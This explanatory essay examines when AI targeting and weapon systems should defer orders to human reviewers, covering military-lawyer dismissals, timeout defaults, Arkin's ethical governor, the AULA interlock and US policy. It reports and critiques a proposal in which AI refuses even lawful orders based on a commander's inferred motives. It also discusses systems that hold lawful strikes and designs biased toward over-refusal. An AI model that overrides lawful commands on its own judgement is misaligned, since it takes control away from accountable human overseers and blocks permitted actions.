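An adviser who fears being fired for objecting may object less often, so the dismissal of senior American military lawyers in February 2025 matters to a deferral policy, although it had nothing to do with AI.

Accounts differ on how many top military lawyers Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired. He asked for nominations for the top legal job in the Army, Navy and Air Force. AP's *Hegseth says he fired the top military lawyers* (2025) reports that he fired the heads of the Army and Air Force legal branches, and that the Navy's had retired about two months earlier. *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025) adds that the admiral already filling in at the Navy stayed on. Maurer and others who count three firings therefore seem to include the Navy post, which was already vacant.

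Hegseth's stated reason for the firings was that the lawyers were not "well-suited" to give recommendations when lawful orders are given. He said he wanted sound constitutional advice from lawyers who did not exist to be roadblocks. Overt Defense's *Hegseth* (2025) reports that he called one law professor's criticism "hyperbole". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?* reports that he also intended to "open up" how replacements were chosen.

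There is a serious argument behind the word "roadblocks". A lawyer who objects to lawful strikes can get soldiers killed, and an elected government is entitled to advisers who help it do what the law allows. In the example, if the adviser's false-alarm rate rose above about 27 per cent while the miss rate for unlawful orders stayed at 15 per cent, the adviser would no longer do better than the uninvolved commander.

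The opposing argument is that these jobs are not political. A post on Duke University's Lawfire blog, *Is independent, nonpartisan legal advice from military lawyers on the chopping block?* (2025), points out that nobody expects senior military lawyers to change with the administration, unlike politically appointed civilian lawyers. Maurer expects the effect to reach thousands of junior lawyers, who may stop raising routine legal risks if their superiors reward compliance. The *New York Times*, as quoted in ABA Journal's *Top military lawyers are fired; will replacements allow more aggressive battlefield approach?*, saw the dismissals as part of a push for a more aggressive force, "potentially less hindered by the laws of armed conflict".

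If Maurer is right, advisers' false alarms would fall and their misses would rise. If false alarms in the example dropped from 15 to 5 per cent, the adviser would still lose the advantage over the commander once misses passed about 30 per cent. So the two sides disagree partly about these two error rates, and neither has published an estimate of them. AP noted that no reason relating to the lawyers' conduct was given for the removals, so the public has no evidence that the two men had objected to lawful orders too often. Without that evidence, the critics have the better case, because the dismissals gave every other military lawyer a reason to avoid objecting, whether or not the objection was sound.

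The Independent, citing CNN, reports that Hegseth later fired several more officers who had led the services' legal branches. Maurer also warns that no law requires lawyers at tactical and operational headquarters, so a defense secretary could remove them by directive. If that happened, a barracks system that had learned to rely on legal advisers would have to send doubtful orders to commanders or refuse them.

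### What the system does while it waits

A system that asks a question also needs a rule for what to do until the answer arrives. It can hold fire, or proceed with the order unless someone stops it. It can also start with one and switch to the other after a time limit.

Holding is usually the safer choice when the order is to strike a building, but if the hold lasts until the chance to attack has passed, the result is the same as refusing the order.

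If nobody replies before the time limit, the system should do whatever it would have done with nobody to ask, because a lack of reply is not evidence about whether the order is lawful. It should therefore cancel the barracks order. It should go ahead with an order that has a 10 per cent chance of being unlawful, since the expected loss is 1.0 for complying and 2.7 for refusing.

The wrong default can make it a mistake to ask the adviser when asking would otherwise be sensible. If the barracks system strikes when time runs out, each unanswered request has an expected loss of 3.5 (3.0 for complying and 0.5 for the wait), and refusing at the start is better than asking once the adviser fails to answer about 37 per cent of requests. If the system cancels instead, the expected loss is 2.6 (2.1 for refusing and 0.5 for the wait), and asking remains worthwhile until the adviser fails to answer about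 63 per cent of requests.

The default also depends on national law, because American and Australian rules differ on what to do when a request for clarification goes unanswered. According to Walker-Munro, the Australian duty includes refusing an order that is partly ambiguous but clearly involves illegal conduct.

Holding fire while someone reviews the order does not work when an attack will arrive before the review ends. If a missile will hit a ship in 40 seconds and the reviewer needs a minute, waiting means accepting the hit. It is more practical to let the defensive system fire within limits that commanders set beforehand, while an operator watches and can stop it. The system could still mistake something else for an attack, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did when they shot down an airliner. Strict limits on what the system may treat as an attack therefore matter more here than asking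 a reviewer who has no time to answer.

A drone that has lost communications cannot ask a commander or a legal adviser. Suppose the link fails while a drone is on its way to the barracks, and its camera then shows children in the yard. It should refuse if the chance that the strike is unlawful is above about 23 per cent. An enemy who knows this has a reason to jam the link, since jamming would stop some lawful strikes. But a drone that attacked whenever it lost contact would be worse, because jamming would then remove the last chance to prevent an unlawful strike.

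### Who is answerable afterwards

A deferral can leave it unclear who made the decision. The commander may think the lawyer approved the strike, the lawyer may think the commander decided, and both may assume the system had checked the building. To prevent this, the system needs to record who received the order, what evidence that person saw, when they answered, and which default applied if they did not.

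*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that Australian defence policy requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for each function that uses AI, and rules out transferring accountability to a technology. This works well when a named person answers the request, but it is less clear who is accountable when the request times out and a default applies. The officer who chose the default would be the natural person to hold responsible, which would also give that officer a reason to choose it carefully.

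The same should apply to false refusals. If the system holds a lawful strike and the soldiers in the barracks then kill people, the delay came from loss values and thresholds that someone approved. An army that investigates only bad strikes would teach its designers to build systems that refuse too often.

### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2007, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, published the best-known early design for a weapon that can refuse to fire. He expanded it in the book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). Its central part is an ethical governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor checks each use of lethal force the robot proposes against rules drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. It permits the robot to fire only if no rule forbids the attack and at least one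 requires it.

A second part, the responsibility advisor, tells the operator before a mission what the robot may do and asks them to accept responsibility for it. During the mission, it explains any refusal. The operator can override the refusal but takes explicit responsibility for doing so.

Because a person can override the robot's refusal and make the final decision, the refusal is a kind of deferral. Arkin's design holds that person responsible but doesn't estimate how often they would be wrong. If the operator who can override the governor also chose the target, the decision goes back to the least independent reviewer. The governor could also apply every rule correctly and still permit the strike if its database wrongly lists the building as a barracks.

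### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues published the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a much broader design for AI agents in business and government as well as defence. An official registry ties each AI system to a legally responsible person or organisation. Each system's limits are written in machine-readable legal documents, which in a military system would include the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan.

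Before the system acts, a component called the legal interlock compares the proposed act with those documents. It can allow the act, deny it or escalate it to a named commander with an exact description. For selected kinds of attack, several officers can each have an interlock, and the system may use force only if all of them allow it. AULA logs each verdict and approval under an officer's name.

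Under AULA, the system carries its rules with it, so the interlock keeps applying them when communications fail. The mission plan also sets an area, a period and the permitted kinds of target, and the system loses its authority once it goes beyond them. Blycha and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a mountain rescue drone. A chip inside the drone blocks any manoeuvre outside its limits, with or without a link, and sends back a record of its decisions once the link returns.

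Under another rule, which concerns independence, an AI agent may not approve a request from a copy it created, because that would return the decision to the group whose conduct the request was supposed to check. The same reasoning applies to a commander who reviews their own order.

In the barracks case, AULA has two weaknesses. First, it is better at checking whether a machine has stayed within its orders than whether the orders are lawful. The documents can incorporate legislation and court decisions, so an unlawful order could in principle fail the check, but the officer who approves the mission plan also sets much of what the interlock enforces. Second, the interlock can reject data whose origin it can't verify, but an outdated database entry may still be authentic. The designers would need to add a maximum age for target data or require the system to compare it with new images.

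AULA also uses a set of rules rather than a learned deferral policy. It sends a case to the commander named in the documents, regardless of that commander's error rate. An army could combine the two by using the interlock to enforce the fixed limits and a learned policy to choose the reviewer, but nobody has tested this combination. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and list real-world validation as an open question.

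### American policy on human judgement in weapons

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Department for keeping the quoted phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it.

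The directive contains something close to a deferral rule. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. This rule wouldn't stop an attack on the barracks, because the commander intended that attack. The duty to follow the law of war falls on the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon.

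Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. One exception covers systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. An operator must supervise these systems, and they may target only materiel, such as incoming missiles.

The directive applies only to weapon systems. The barracks system assigns strikes to aircraft but has no weapon of its own, so the directive may not cover it at all, even though its choices determine which buildings the aircraft attack.

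These rules may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That deadline passed in early September, and Blycha and colleagues found no public sign of an update by November. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision, including that it might curtail human judgement over force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

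Written rules also need people to enforce them. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. A congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects do not always follow the Department's own guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The Pentagon also plans to put its scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, with a first operational capability by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The number of orders that pass through machines will probably grow faster than the number of people who check how the machines handle them.

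### The case against letting a machine question orders

Some people would object that a weapon should not question its commander. An army relies on orders being carried out, and an elected government controls the army through the chain of command. A machine that can refuse orders gives some of that control to whoever wrote its software. The White House memorandum reflects this concern by requiring AI that is "steerable, and controllable" and requiring agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of a system that troops depend on. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, assess a memorandum that places accountability for AI in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

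The objection also has a moral version. Some legal writers whom Grimal and Pollard cite hold that disobeying an unlawful order takes agency and nuanced reasoning, which a machine may not have.

An enemy who learned that a washing line delays a strike could also exploit the system by hanging one at every barracks. If children's clothes then appeared as often at barracks as at shelters, they would be worthless as evidence, and a system trained on older images would needlessly delay lawful attacks.

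Grimal and Pollard reply by comparing such AI to aircraft anti-stall systems, which correct a pilot's error without anyone considering it an insult to the pilot. They also argue that commanders will have to use such AI as part of their legal duty to take precautions, and should respect its refusals. In their proposal, the machine would reject even a lawful order if it detected human failings such as revenge or self-preservation behind it.

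The analogy also weakens their argument, as they partly acknowledge. A malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of every Boeing 737 Max in 2019. A barracks system that refused an order because it had misread one image would be making a similar mistake, and the commander, like the pilot, would have to regain control. Rejecting lawful orders because of a commander's supposed motives would be even harder to justify, since a lawful attack doesn't become unlawful because the commander is angry.

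But these objections apply mostly to refusal. A system that defers leaves the decision with a person and adds information that the person may not have had. It doesn't need moral agency to notice that a database entry is two years old and that the newest images contradict it. Deferring also doesn't obviously breach the memorandum, which defines the chain of command as existing "to accomplish a lawful objective" and requires AI to operate in accordance with the law. A check that the armed forces chose, tested and can switch off is much easier to reconcile with the memorandum than a contractor's hidden veto, which would conflict with it.

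The enemy's washing lines are a good reason to keep testing the system, but they would also fool a careful human observer. If an army stopped looking at the images, it would avoid the trick but lose the chance to find real families.

Deferral does not fully answer the objection, because sometimes every available reviewer is too unreliable to be worth asking. The calculation then favours refusing the order, and the objection is strongest in these cases. Armed forces could reduce the conflict by treating the refusal as a hold, which an officer with no part in the original order could lift after seeing the images and signing for the decision. If the officer who gave the order could lift the hold alone, the system would in effect be deferring to a reviewer it had already found too unreliable to ask.
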